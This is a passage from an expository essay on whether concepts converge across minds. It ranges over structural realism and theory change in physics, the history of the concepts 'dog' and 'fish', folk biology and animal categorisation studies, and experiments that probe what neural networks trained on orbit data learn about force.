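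The mathematician Max Newman had found a difficulty with such views in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Suppose a theory's only claim is that three hidden things stand in some relation that puts them in order. In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, and the pairs (dog, chair), (chair, Moon) and (dog, Moon) put a dog, a chair and the Moon in order. The theory is therefore true as long as at least three things exist. More generally, any collection with enough members can have any structure we like.

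One reply is that the relation must be natural or causal, which rules out arbitrary lists. But anyone who says this claims to know more than the relation's structure. Another reply is to keep words such as "extended", which apply to both visible and hidden things. James Ladyman and others reject the assumption that a relation is just a list of pairs.

Newman's objection is less damaging to Fresnel's equations than to Russell's theory, because we can measure how bright the reflected light is. Aliens who used an equation of the same form to predict reflections from glass would share something substantial with us, even if they had never thought of light as a wave in a field. They would not share our optics if they used it to calculate interest on loans instead.

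### Kuhn's doubt about direction

Thomas Kuhn, the historian who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), agreed that Newton's mechanics solves more problems than Aristotle's, and Einstein's more than Newton's. But he saw no consistent direction in their accounts of what exists. He thought general relativity was in some important respects closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. Falling seems to be one of them. For both Aristotle and Einstein, a dropped stone falls by nature, whereas for Newton a force pulls it down.

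Rovelli, who objects to a version of Kuhn's views popular among physicists, replies that scientists have kept far more than they have discarded. They are not going to discover that the Earth is flat or that matter has no atoms. This is true, but Kuhn's doubt was about what the world is fundamentally made of, and physicists no longer consider atoms fundamental.

A better reply may be that each of the three theories treats less as special than the one before. Aristotle's cosmos has a special place, its centre. Newton's laws single out no place or speed, but they do single out unaccelerated motion through a fixed geometry. In general relativity, even the geometry depends on what matter is present. On this view, Einstein again treated falling as natural, as Aristotle had, but did not bring back natural places. However, we chose this direction after seeing where the theories went, and it may not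 predict the next one.

Kyle Stanford made another argument from history in 2006. The evidence physicists had in 1700 fitted general relativity as well as it fitted Newton's theory, but they could not compare the two because nobody had thought of general relativity. Scientists have often been in this position, so today's physicists have probably also failed to think of theories that fit their evidence. Stanford's critics answer that such theories need not worry us if they would preserve most of what we now believe, as Einstein's preserved most of Newton's predictions. But the argument matters more for other minds, because another species might think of theories in a different order from us, and the one it held at any given time might never have occurred to a human being.

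### How smoothly one theory turns into the next

If structure survives because old equations are limiting cases of new ones, the kind of limit matters. Margot Stakenborg's 2026 essay *An Ontology of Representations*, which questions whether theories must end in one unified account, argues that these limits are often singular.

Going from Einstein's theory back to Newton's changes the numbers smoothly but the geometry abruptly. At low speeds, the fractional correction to momentum is about *v*²/2*c*², which shrinks steadily to zero if we imagine the speed of light, *c*, growing without limit. But for any finite *c*, however large, if two events are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in time, there is no fact about which came first. The whole universe shares a single present moment, as it does in Newton's theory, only when *c* is infinite.

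Mathematicians make this limit rigorous by using a version of Newtonian gravity that Élie Cartan devised in the 1920s. It treats gravity as a curvature of spacetime, an idea Newton did not have. Stakenborg adds that whether relativity reduces to Newton's theory depends on which quantities we want the limit to approximate.

The bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool are another of these cases. They appear where the surface of the water bends many rays of light to the same place. Ray theory implies that the brightness there is infinite, while wave theory implies that it is finite and that fine fringes surround each line. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that we need both theories to understand the pattern, since rays explain where the lines are and waves explain the fringes. A computer could calculate the whole pattern from the wave equation without using rays, but the calculation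 would not give us a short explanation of why the lines are where they are. A mind that wanted one would therefore have a use for the old concept of a ray.

Stakenborg also objects that physicists must make choices when they derive one theory from another. To calculate the entropy of a gas, for example, they first decide which arrangements of its molecules to count as the same. Suppose a box contains one variety of argon on the left and another on the right, in equal amounts, and somebody removes the wall between them. A physicist who can distinguish the varieties finds that the entropy has risen by one bit per atom, while one who cannot finds no change in entropy.

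The two physicists don't really disagree, because each can work out what the other will find from what the other's instruments detect. But the choice affects which quantities a mind bothers to define. Stakenborg also points out that a gas of molecules and a gas of light can both have a temperature, though they consist of quite different things. She takes this as support for seeing temperature as a useful summary. It could equally be a reason to expect other minds to have the concept, because bodies in contact tend towards the same temperature whatever they are made of.

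### The same theory with different basic quantities

Cartan's version reformulates Newton's theory of gravity, and mechanics as a whole has at least three formulations. Suppose you throw a ball straight up and catch it at the same height two seconds later.

In Newton's formulation, the basic quantities are force and acceleration. Gravity pulls on the ball with a force *mg*, so its upward velocity falls by *g* = 9.8 metres per second every second. To come back after two seconds, it must rise 4.9 metres.

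The Lagrangian formulation, which grew out of the work of the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, does not start with forces. It gives each possible path a number called the action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the whole flight:

*S* = ∫ (½*mv*² − *mgh*) d*t*.

In this case, the ball takes the path with the least action. We can try paths of the form *h* = *At*(2 − *t*), which all start and end at your hand. The action per kilogram is (4/3)(*A*² − *gA*). It is zero if the ball stays in your hand or rises 9.8 metres. It is lowest, at about −32, when *A* = *g*/2 and the ball rises 4.9 metres.

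In the Hamiltonian formulation, which William Rowan Hamilton developed in the 1830s, the basic quantities are position and momentum, *p*. The total energy, *H* = *p*²/2*m* + *mgh*, determines how both of them change:

d*h*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* = *p*/*m* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*h* = −*mg*.

The ball again rises 4.9 metres.

Aliens could therefore predict every throw without treating force as basic, as Siegel suggested, and neural networks that learn from physical data may also settle on one formulation or another. The choice of formulation can still affect later research, so two traditions that made the same predictions might go on to look for different theories. Friction is easiest to handle with Newton's forces, while the founders of quantum mechanics relied heavily on Hamilton's equations.

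Cartan's version also makes the concept of gravity harder to define. A species could think of gravity as curvature and still make all of Newton's predictions, including the wrong one for Mercury. So the move from force to curvature, which looks like the largest change between Newton and Einstein, is partly a change of formulation. The finite speed of light and the extra 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit are changes in the theory itself.

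### What a dog has been

Changes in the concept of a dog are less obvious than changes in physics. Aristotle placed dogs among the four-footed animals that bear live young. He reported that Spartan hounds carry their puppies for about 60 days, close to the modern figure of 63. He also wrote that dogs mated with wolves near Cyrene, in North Africa, and repeated a story that Indian dogs were descended from a tiger.

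Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who founded modern classification, named the dog *Canis familiaris* in 1758 and distinguished it from the wolf by its upturned tail. He put foxes and hyenas in the same genus as dogs, but zoologists now think hyenas are closer to cats. Charles Darwin believed that dogs came from several wild species. Geneticists now trace them to a population of grey wolves that no longer exists.

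The theory of what a dog is has changed about as much as the theory of why stones fall. Linnaeus at first thought of species as separate creations, while a modern zoologist thinks of them as branches of a family tree. The list of animals that people call dogs has lasted, but so has the list of things that fall when dropped, and Aristotle, Newton and Einstein would have agreed about nearly all of it. Physics seems to have changed more than the concept of a dog partly because we are comparing a theory in physics with a list of examples for dogs.

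Zoologists still disagree about which animals are dogs and whether dogs are a separate species from wolves. Dingoes reached Australia at least 3,500 years ago and have lived wild there ever since. Mathew Crowther and other zoologists argued in 2014 that they are a species of their own, *Canis dingo*. Stephen Jackson and others replied in 2017 that they are dogs that went wild. Some authorities list all dogs as a subspecies of the wolf, *Canis lupus familiaris*, and others keep Linnaeus's name, *Canis familiaris*. Zoologists can agree on every fact about the animals and still classify them differently. Dogs and wolves can have fertile puppies together, which is a reason to combine them if species are defined by interbreeding, but a zoologist who gives more weight to their separate histories and behaviour has a reason to keep them apart.

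### Why "fish" changed and "dog" did not

The everyday concept of a fish used to include whales and dolphins. Aristotle separated them from fish because they breathe air and suckle their young, but most people did not follow him. Linnaeus classed whales as fish in 1735 and did not move them to the mammals until 1758. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law about inspecting fish oil covered whale oil. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that it did. Today most English speakers would agree with the naturalist.

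Quine described this kind of change, in which scientists replace an obvious similarity with a theoretical one. Biologists have since taken it further. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so any complete branch of the family tree that contains all fish also contains cows. Many biologists have therefore given up "fish" as a formal group, but people who buy fish for dinner still use the word as they did before.

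The concept of a dog may have lasted because it was right. When geneticists compare the DNA of dogs and living wolves, the dogs mostly form a group of their own. People drew this boundary thousands of years before anyone could compare DNA, so the result is independent evidence for the category. Similar comparisons don't support "fish" as a group of its own.

The concept of a dog may also have lasted because it is useful. People have always had reasons to tell dogs from other animals. Different societies have used dogs for hunting, guarding, pulling sledges, company and food, yet have counted much the same animals as dogs. Usefulness can explain why people kept a word for dogs, but it does not by itself explain why the word kept applying to much the same animals.

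The concept of a dog may also have lasted because people rarely use it outside the conditions in which it arose. Newton's mechanics would seem just as permanent if nobody had studied fast particles or measured Mercury's orbit precisely. "Dog" also becomes hard to apply in unusual cases. Some dogs have a contagious cancer that spreads when its living cells pass from one animal to another. All of those cells descend from a single dog that lived several thousand years ago, so the cancer belongs to the dog family tree by ancestry, but nobody would call it a dog.

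The DNA evidence suggests that people were right about typical dogs. The concept seems to have survived unclear cases mainly because most people never have to decide whether a dingo, let alone a tumour, is a dog.

### Three traditions of astronomy

These histories mostly follow one tradition, in which each thinker knew the work of earlier ones. Galileo argued with Aristotle in print, and Newton built on Galileo. We can use these histories to study whether concepts converge over time, but to learn whether they converge across minds, we would need people who studied the same thing without contact with each other.

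Astronomy comes closest to showing that separate peoples can arrive at the same concepts. Babylonian astronomers put the average time from one new moon to the next at 29.530594 days, within about half a second of the modern value. The Maya, in Central America, had no contact with them. A table in the Dresden Codex, one of the few surviving Maya books, fits 405 of these months into 11,960 days, an average of 29.53086 days, which is about 24 seconds too long. Both peoples also knew that Venus goes through its cycle of appearances almost exactly five times in eight years.

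Babylonian and Maya theories of the heavens were very different. The Babylonians used arithmetic, with quantities that rose and fell by fixed steps, and as far as we know they had no geometrical model. The Maya counted whole days and fitted the counts to their ritual calendar. They divided the 584-day cycle of Venus into periods of 236, 90, 250 and 8 days. The total is very accurate, but the second period, when Venus is hidden behind the Sun, actually lasts about 50 days.

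Greek astronomers explained motion in the sky with circles. Hipparchus moved the centre of the Sun's circle away from the Earth to account for the unequal seasons, and Ptolemy later let the planets vary their speed. Rovelli notes that both men contradicted Aristotle without much hesitation. Hipparchus took the Greek value for the month from the Babylonians, so it is not a third independent result.

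The periods agree because a long count spreads any timing error over many months. Misjudging the start or end of a 405-month count by a whole day changes the average month by less than four minutes, and a longer count reduces the error further. Any patient observer of the Moon will therefore get nearly the same number. Theories need not agree in this way, because arithmetic, circles and ritual counts could all give useful predictions.

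The Maya might have arrived at something like Newton's mechanics given another thousand years undisturbed. We can't tell, because only one tradition ever got that far, and by then its members were in contact with much of the world. The concept of a dog hasn't been tested independently either. The Maya had dogs and a word for them, but people had brought the animals from Asia and may have brought the concept too. The people in both cases were also all human, with the same kind of eyes and brain.

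## How people, languages and animals compare

Unlike dogs, most wild plants and animals did not spread around the world with people, so researchers can ask whether people in distant societies divide up their local species in similar ways.

### From toy poodle to animal

Brent Berlin, an American anthropologist who worked with the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, thought that people everywhere sort living things into the same few ranks. *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran, 1998) sets out his scheme. The broadest rank contains only plants and animals. Below it are life forms such as bird, fish and tree, and then what Berlin called generics, such as robin, oak and dog. Some generics have subdivisions, such as poodle, and a few of these have their own, such as toy poodle. Generics are by far the most numerous. Berlin thought they correspond to the smallest gaps in nature that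 people easily notice, and described them as "figuratively crying out to be named" (quoted in Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996, *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*).

In 1997 Alejandro López, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and others compared 12 Itza' Maya from the rainforest of Guatemala with 12 students from rural Michigan. Each person sorted cards naming local mammals into piles of animals that belonged together by nature. They then combined the piles step by step until they saw no reason to go on, and finally split the first piles further. The researchers measured the distance between two animals by how far the smallest piles had to be combined before both animals were in the same pile. They averaged these distances for each group and compared the results with the classification biologists use.

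Most of the names, 30 of the 40 Michigan names and 36 of the 42 Itza' names, already matched a single biological species. Atran, Medin and Ross (2002), in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, give average correlations from their studies of several Maya and American groups, which covered birds, fish, reptiles and trees as well as mammals. Folk and scientific classifications correlated at about 0.75 at the generic level (the level of "dog"), but only at about 0.5 once the higher ranks were included. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of distances that the other accounts for, here about 56% and 25%.

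The Itza' whom Medin and Atran describe in *The Native Mind* were elders with no formal education, so they did not learn their classification in school. But scientific classification is not a fully independent check, because European naturalists started from the folk kinds of their own countries. Atran notes that folk classifications match scientific ones best when biologists classify by visible features and worst when they classify strictly by ancestry.

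Both groups put the opossum with skunks and porcupines, which it resembles, although it is a marsupial and only distantly related to the other mammals in either place. The Itza' put foxes with cats, while the Americans put them with dogs. The Itza' knew that foxes have snouts and paws like a dog's and mate as dogs do, but gave more weight to size and hunting habits. Watanabe's theorem does not determine how to weight features, and the two groups weighted them differently.

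### Why the cassowary is not a bird

The higher ranks vary more. In 1967 the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer described how the Karam of the New Guinea highlands classify the cassowary, a flightless bird about as tall as a person. The Karam have a word that covers flying birds and bats, but they put the cassowary in a category of its own. It looks unlike other birds, with feathers like coarse hair and almost no wings, but Bulmer thought this was only part of the reason. The Karam also spoke of cassowaries as a kind of cousin, and hunters had to follow special rules when they killed one.

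The Rofaifo, another people of New Guinea, group cassowaries with mammals. The Itza' put bats with birds, and the Rangi of Tanzania put reptiles with insects and worms. These peoples still recognise the cassowary or the bat as a kind, but they disagree about which larger group it belongs to, much as English speakers once did about whales.

### Gaps in nature or habits of mind

Berlin attributed the agreement about generics to gaps in the world, but Atran attributes it mainly to the human mind, based on another experiment with the Itza' and people from Michigan. The researchers told people that all members of a group could catch an invented disease, and asked whether all members of a larger group could too. When the Itza' reasoned from a subdivision to its generic, as from red squirrels to squirrels, they said "all" in 49% of cases. They said it far less often when they reasoned from a generic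 to a life form, as from squirrels to mammals. The Americans showed the same sharp drop at the same rank.

This was surprising, because the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found that students in California knew most about plants and animals at the level of "tree" and "fish". On one nature walk, American students had no name more specific than "tree" for 75% of the species they saw. Yet they expected beeches to share hidden properties that elms might lack, even if they couldn't tell a beech from an elm. Atran concludes that people are born expecting living things to come in kinds, each with its own inner nature. Medin and Atran suggest that such constraints explain why people who have met quite different dogs form roughly the same concept of a dog.

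Coley and colleagues offer a less ambitious explanation of the students' expectation. English speakers learn that a red oak is a kind of oak and an oak is a kind of tree, and they may infer from the names alone that "oak" is the informative level. On either explanation, the expectation came from something other than experience with oaks. A mind without human instincts or a human language might not share it, but could still discover the kinds by noticing which features occur together.

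People with similar classifications can also draw different conclusions from them. If Americans hear that goats and mice share some unfamiliar property, they tend to infer that most mammals have it, because goats and mice are so different. The Itza' are more likely to look for a local cause, such as bats biting both animals and passing something on.

### How many concepts of a penguin there are

Most people who know the word "penguin" apply it to the same animals, but they may think of those animals differently. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of ten common animal concepts. They asked about 900 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Each person compared 36 pairs of animals with one target animal, and saw every pair twice. Across the whole experiment, which also covered politicians,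 people repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. If everyone had the same concept and sometimes answered carelessly, two people should agree about as often as one person repeats an answer.

A computer program then grouped people with similar answers, adding another group only when this predicted the answers sufficiently better. In samples of 100 people, it found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept.

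To estimate how many versions they had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species in a forest. In its basic form, it adds about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of versions found, where *f*₁ is the number of versions held by only one person and *f*₂ is the number held by exactly two. If 100 people have ten versions between them, with four held by one person and two held by exactly two, the method adds 4²/(2 × 2) = 4, for a total of 14. The researchers concluded that common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population.

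Celeste Kidd, who led the research, told Scientific American that two random people have about a 12% chance of sharing a concept of a penguin (*People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*). We would expect that figure if there were about eight equally common versions of the concept. It is slightly below the range the published paper gives for animals, which is roughly 14 to 70%. *I say dog, you say chicken?* (Pohl, 2023) reports that people agreed much more about eagles.

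In a second experiment, people answered yes-or-no questions about the animals' features. Nearly everyone said that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Kidd mentions a similar disagreement about whether penguins are heavy, which she attributes to few people having lifted one.

These figures probably exaggerate how little people share. Few people have a settled opinion on whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and someone who makes up an answer may remember it when the question is repeated. That would raise the 88% without showing that the person had a stable concept. People also aren't told which similarities matter. One person may group penguins with whales because both swim, and another may group them with chickens because both have beaks, although both people know that penguins swim and have beaks. The program would count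 these as two versions of the concept, even if the people disagree only about how much each similarity matters.

### Why people rarely notice

People in these experiments typically guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even about answers that hardly anyone else gave. Ordinary conversation seldom corrects this mistake. One person may recognise dogs mainly by their shape and another by how they move and bark, but the two will nearly always point to the same animals, because these traits occur together. Since few animals are halfway between a dog and a cat, people can draw the boundary in slightly different places without finding out.

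There is no clear gap between cups and bowls. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) describes a 1973 study in which the linguist William Labov varied the height and width of vessels and asked people what to call them. They agreed about the extreme shapes but not about those in between. Martí and colleagues deliberately asked about borderline cases, such as whether dusk is day or night and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. They found about five versions of each word's meaning, even for words as common as "day".

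People can agree on which animals are dogs while disagreeing about whether dogs are clever, dirty or dangerous. The first agreement requires only that each person's way of recognising dogs works on the animals they meet.

### "Dog" in 41 languages

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages. They used a program similar to Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, and ran it separately on each language's Wikipedia. For every word, they took its 100 closest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to the translated word. In English, for example, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful" and 0.51 to "delicate", but the similarities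 between the French translations are only 0.22 and 0.20. A meaning's alignment is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation and all pairs of languages.

"Dog" had an alignment of 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" only 0.12. When the researchers compared two collections of English texts, the average alignment for words was 0.53, so 0.37 is high for a comparison between languages. The best-aligned words were those for numbers, periods of time and close relatives, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Words for concrete things were no better aligned overall than words for abstract ones.

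Number words may align well across languages because each gets its meaning largely from its relations to the others, as "force" and "electron" do and "dog" does to a lesser extent. But shared conventions may also explain the alignment, since most of these languages count in tens and their speakers use the same calendar, which they did not invent separately. The alignment is lower where the counting systems differ. French, for example, builds 80 as four twenties, and some Danish number words still reflect an old system based on twenty.

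Languages also aligned better if their speakers had similar cultures, even after Thompson and colleagues allowed for distance and shared history. The differences are therefore unlikely to be just noise. But the method leaves out anything people know about dogs but don't write down, and its results matched human judgements of Dutch and English translations only moderately, with a correlation of 0.33. Other researchers later reached a different conclusion about concrete words. They found that words such as "hand", "tree" and "pot" varied less than abstract ones, according to *Large-scale data study offers insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication* (Steimer, 2023).

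### What animals learn and what they notice

Animals can show whether a category depends on having a word for it. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* reviews experiments in which pigeons learned to separate pictures with people in them from pictures without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Macaques, gorillas and orangutans have also learned to sort pictures this way.

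In 2001 David Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to separate cats from dogs. The researchers used a computer to blend pictures of three kinds of cat with pictures of three breeds of dog, in varying proportions. A monkey saw one picture, then another a second later, and had to release a lever if both were on the same side of the halfway point between cat and dog. The monkeys were right about 90% of the time, even with blends that were 60% cat and 40% dog. Many cells in the front part of their brains responded in a similar way to all the cats and in a different way to all the dogs, with a sharp change at the boundary.

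The researchers then retrained one monkey to sort the same pictures into three new groups, each of which combined a kind of cat with a breed of dog. The cells came to reflect the new groups and largely stopped distinguishing cats from dogs. The monkey had learned whichever categories earned it juice, so its earlier success at sorting cats from dogs does not show that monkeys would separate them without training.

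Dogs can learn to pick out other dogs in photographs. In 2008 Friederike Range and colleagues trained four dogs to choose photographs of dogs over photographs of landscapes by touching a screen. The dogs still chose correctly when both photographs showed landscapes and only one included a dog. In 2013 Dominique Autier-Dérian and colleagues found that nine dogs could tell the faces of many dog breeds from those of other species, including people. Both groups were rewarded with food. Pigeons have learned to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso, a distinction they probably would not have made without training.

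Experimenters can teach an animal a category, but they don't choose how hard it is to learn. In 1988 Edward Wasserman and colleagues trained some pigeons to peck different keys for different kinds of thing, such as cats and chairs. They trained other pigeons on groups made by mixing the same pictures at random. The first set of pigeons learned much faster. So members of each ordinary kind look alike to pigeons as well as to people, even when, as with chairs, pigeons have no use for them.

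Babies can form some categories without being trained. In 1993 Paul Quinn and colleagues showed photographs of cats to babies aged three to four months. The babies then looked longer at a new dog than at a new cat, which suggests that they had grouped the cats and found the dog unfamiliar. But babies who first saw dogs did not look longer at a new cat, probably because dogs vary so much that a cat did not stand out. So the babies' groups depended on which animals they had just seen.

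Wild vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When researchers in Kenya played recordings of these calls in 1980, the monkeys ran into trees for leopards, looked up for eagles and looked down for snakes. Young vervets sometimes give the eagle call for harmless birds or even a falling leaf, and become more accurate as they grow up. Nobody rewards them with food, but a vervet that ignores eagles may be killed. Vervets' categories follow their needs, as those of Harwood's pixel players did, although eagles would resemble one another even if they were harmless to vervets.

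### Falling balls and untaught physics

Most toddlers learn what a dog is without lessons, but few adults learn Newton's laws that way. In the early 1980s Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked American students to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of a spiral tube lying flat on a table. The ball goes straight because nothing pushes it sideways any longer, but about half of the students drew a path that kept curving. When asked where a ball would land if a walking person dropped it, 49% said directly below the point of release, 6% said behind it, and only 45% knew that it would keep moving forward as it fell.

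The Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes and colleagues published in 1992, tests understanding of Newton's mechanics with multiple-choice questions. One of them asks whether a heavy truck or a small car exerts the greater force when they collide. By Newton's third law the forces are equal, but most beginners choose the truck. The wrong answers on the test come from what untaught students say. Before taking physics, secondary-school students have often scored little better than the 20% or so they would get by guessing.

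Teaching helps less than one might expect. Richard Hake measured a class's progress as the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (after − before)/(100 − before). In his 1998 survey of more than 6,000 students, 14 conventional courses averaged 0.23, while 48 courses in which students spent more time discussing problems averaged 0.48. A class that started at 45% would reach about 58% in a conventional course and 71% in one with more discussion. At Harvard, where most students had already studied physics, a conventional course raised the average only from 70% to 78%.

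Scores also depend on the school system. Lei Bao and colleagues reported in 2009 that Chinese students starting university averaged 86% and American students 49%, although the two groups did equally well on a test of general scientific reasoning. The Chinese students had taken several years of compulsory physics, so their agreement with Newton doesn't show that they each discovered the same truth independently.

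McCloskey thought that untaught people do agree, but on a different theory, in which a moving object carries an internal push, or impetus, that keeps it going and gradually runs out. Scholars in the Middle Ages held similar theories, so people may have come to this idea more than once. The physicist and educator Andrea diSessa doubts that most people have a single theory. As Atran reports, diSessa thinks they have many small pieces of knowledge for different situations, and that impetus at best describes how they think about tosses, not about balance scales or objects on tables. A 1986 experiment by Mary Kaiser and colleagues supports him. People were more likely to draw a straight path for water leaving a curved hose than for a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same.

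People therefore seem to share many expectations about particular situations, rather than one wrong theory that covers them all. Some of these expectations appear very early, since babies expect a sliding object to continue in a straight line until it stops, and don't expect it to jump up and hang in the air. These expectations work well in a world full of friction, as Aristotle's physics did.

Here too it is fairer to compare theories with theories, and people do not arrive at Darwin's theory without being taught it either. They may agree more about animals than about motion, but the explanation they share is also wrong. Atran and colleagues describe experiments in the United States, Mexico and Brazil in which four-year-olds said that a calf raised by pigs would still grow up to be a cow. The children are right, but people in many cultures seem to explain such facts by a hidden essence that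 every member of a species shares, and biologists have found no such essence.

### Agreement about the stars

The people and animals in these studies are all related, live on the surface of the same planet, and deal with things between the size of a seed and a mountain. Their senses also overlap. *Mind Melds*, a paper on how people come to have similar concepts, points out that nobody's "blue" extends into the ultraviolet, because no human sees ultraviolet light. The last common ancestor of people and pigeons lived more than 300 million years ago, so the pigeons' success with cats and chairs is better evidence than agreement among people. Honeybees, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, have learned to sort pictures of flowers, plant stems and landscapes, though researchers trained them with sugar rewards.

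Constellations are less arbitrary than Darwin thought when he wrote that people's grouping of living things is "not arbitrary like the grouping of the stars in constellations". In 2022 Charles Kemp and colleagues compared star groups from 27 cultures and found that many recur, including the Southern Cross. A simple program that joined bright stars lying close together in the sky picked out many of the same groups. But the star at the top of the Southern Cross is about 90 light years away and the one at the foot about 320, so from a planet elsewhere in the galaxy they might be on opposite sides of the sky.

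## Experiments that train neural networks on physical data

People, pigeons and honeybees all have eyes and a distant common ancestor, but an artificial neural network has neither. Researchers can decide exactly what data it learns from. They can also train it from a thousand different sets of random starting weights, whereas human physics has developed only once.

In a typical experiment, researchers use a known law to simulate a simple system, such as a planet orbiting a star. They train a network to predict what happens next, without telling it anything about force, mass or energy, and then look for these quantities inside it. If they find one, it may have arisen because it helps with prediction. The method is limited because researchers can find only what they think to look for, and because the network usually starts from coordinates that people chose.

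Researchers usually look inside a network with a linear probe. Suppose the network turns the recent history of an orbit into a list of numbers, *h*. The researchers find weights *w* and a constant *b* for which *w* · *h* + *b* comes as close as possible to, say, the strength of the force on the planet. They fit the probe on some orbits and test it on others, leaving the network unchanged. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might work out the force from the positions by itself.

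The score is usually *R*². If the true values are *y*, the probe's estimates are *ŷ* and the average true value is *ȳ*, then

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)².

A perfect probe has an *R*² of 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average has an *R*² of 0. Probes with similar scores near 1 can have very different errors. The typical error, as a share of the spread of the values, is √(1 − *R*²), which is 32% for an *R*² of 0.9 and 3% for an *R*² of 0.999.

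### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network received the coordinates of these bodies at regular intervals, as if they were words in a text, and learned to predict the next ones with an *R*² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

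Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, using ellipses, before Newton explained them with a force. To test whether the network had anything like Newton's force, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor.

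They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. To find out what law its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Instead of Newton's *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),

and another was sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not include the distance at all. The symbolic regression was not at fault, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers replaced the network with a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

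A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a star, so the path reveals very little about the planet's mass, on which the force depends. This could make the task unfair, so Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces from each test system, which is enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths reveal both masses. This time the formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁*e*⁻ʳ. This force weakens with distance, but not at the rate Newton's does. If the distance doubles from 10 units to 20, Newton's force becomes 4 times weaker and this one about 22,000 times weaker.

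In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, but being able to state it did not ensure that they applied it to unlabelled numbers. Much stronger models have appeared since.

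### Respecting and distinguishing states

Force might happen to be an awkward quantity for this network, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They give a learner a few examples of a new task and see how it generalises, to discover its inductive bias. If it has learned which situations are really the same, it should treat them alike in the new task.

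The simplest version uses a counter on a row of five squares. The counter starts on the first square and can move right, move left or stay put, and a network learns to predict legal moves. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" lead to the same state because both leave the counter on the second square. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and test how it labels other sequences. They do this 100 times, with new random labels each time.

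A network respects state if it gives the same label to sequences that end on the same square. It distinguishes state if it tends to give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Both measures are needed, because a network that labelled everything 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any squares. Each measure is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for an uninformative one.

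The transformer's preferred moves were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, a transformer whose preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62, lower than the 0.71 and 0.84 of one with no previous training on Othello. The networks were especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. This fits the theorems about agents, in which a learner needs to keep only the distinctions that its tasks require.

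Planets can be in infinitely many states, so for orbits the researchers compared degrees of similarity. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that generalised in terms of these quantities would give similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

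### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a poor result might come from the fine-tuning rather than the original network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment using a linear probe, which leaves the weights unchanged. They tested it on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range. The probe's estimates of the force correlated with the true values at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe applied directly to the coordinates reached only 0.45, so some of the first probe's accuracy must have come from the network's processing of those coordinates.

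Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the network's deeper layers, where fine-tuning had weakened the encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Such narrow data allowed the network to reduce its error through shortcuts that did not work on other examples.

Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave a formula with 1/*r*² and a leftover term that depends on distance and mass. This is much closer to Newton's law than cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) is, but Newton's law multiplies 1/*r*² by both masses and has no leftover term. A correlation of 0.91 also leaves about 17% of the variation in the force unexplained.

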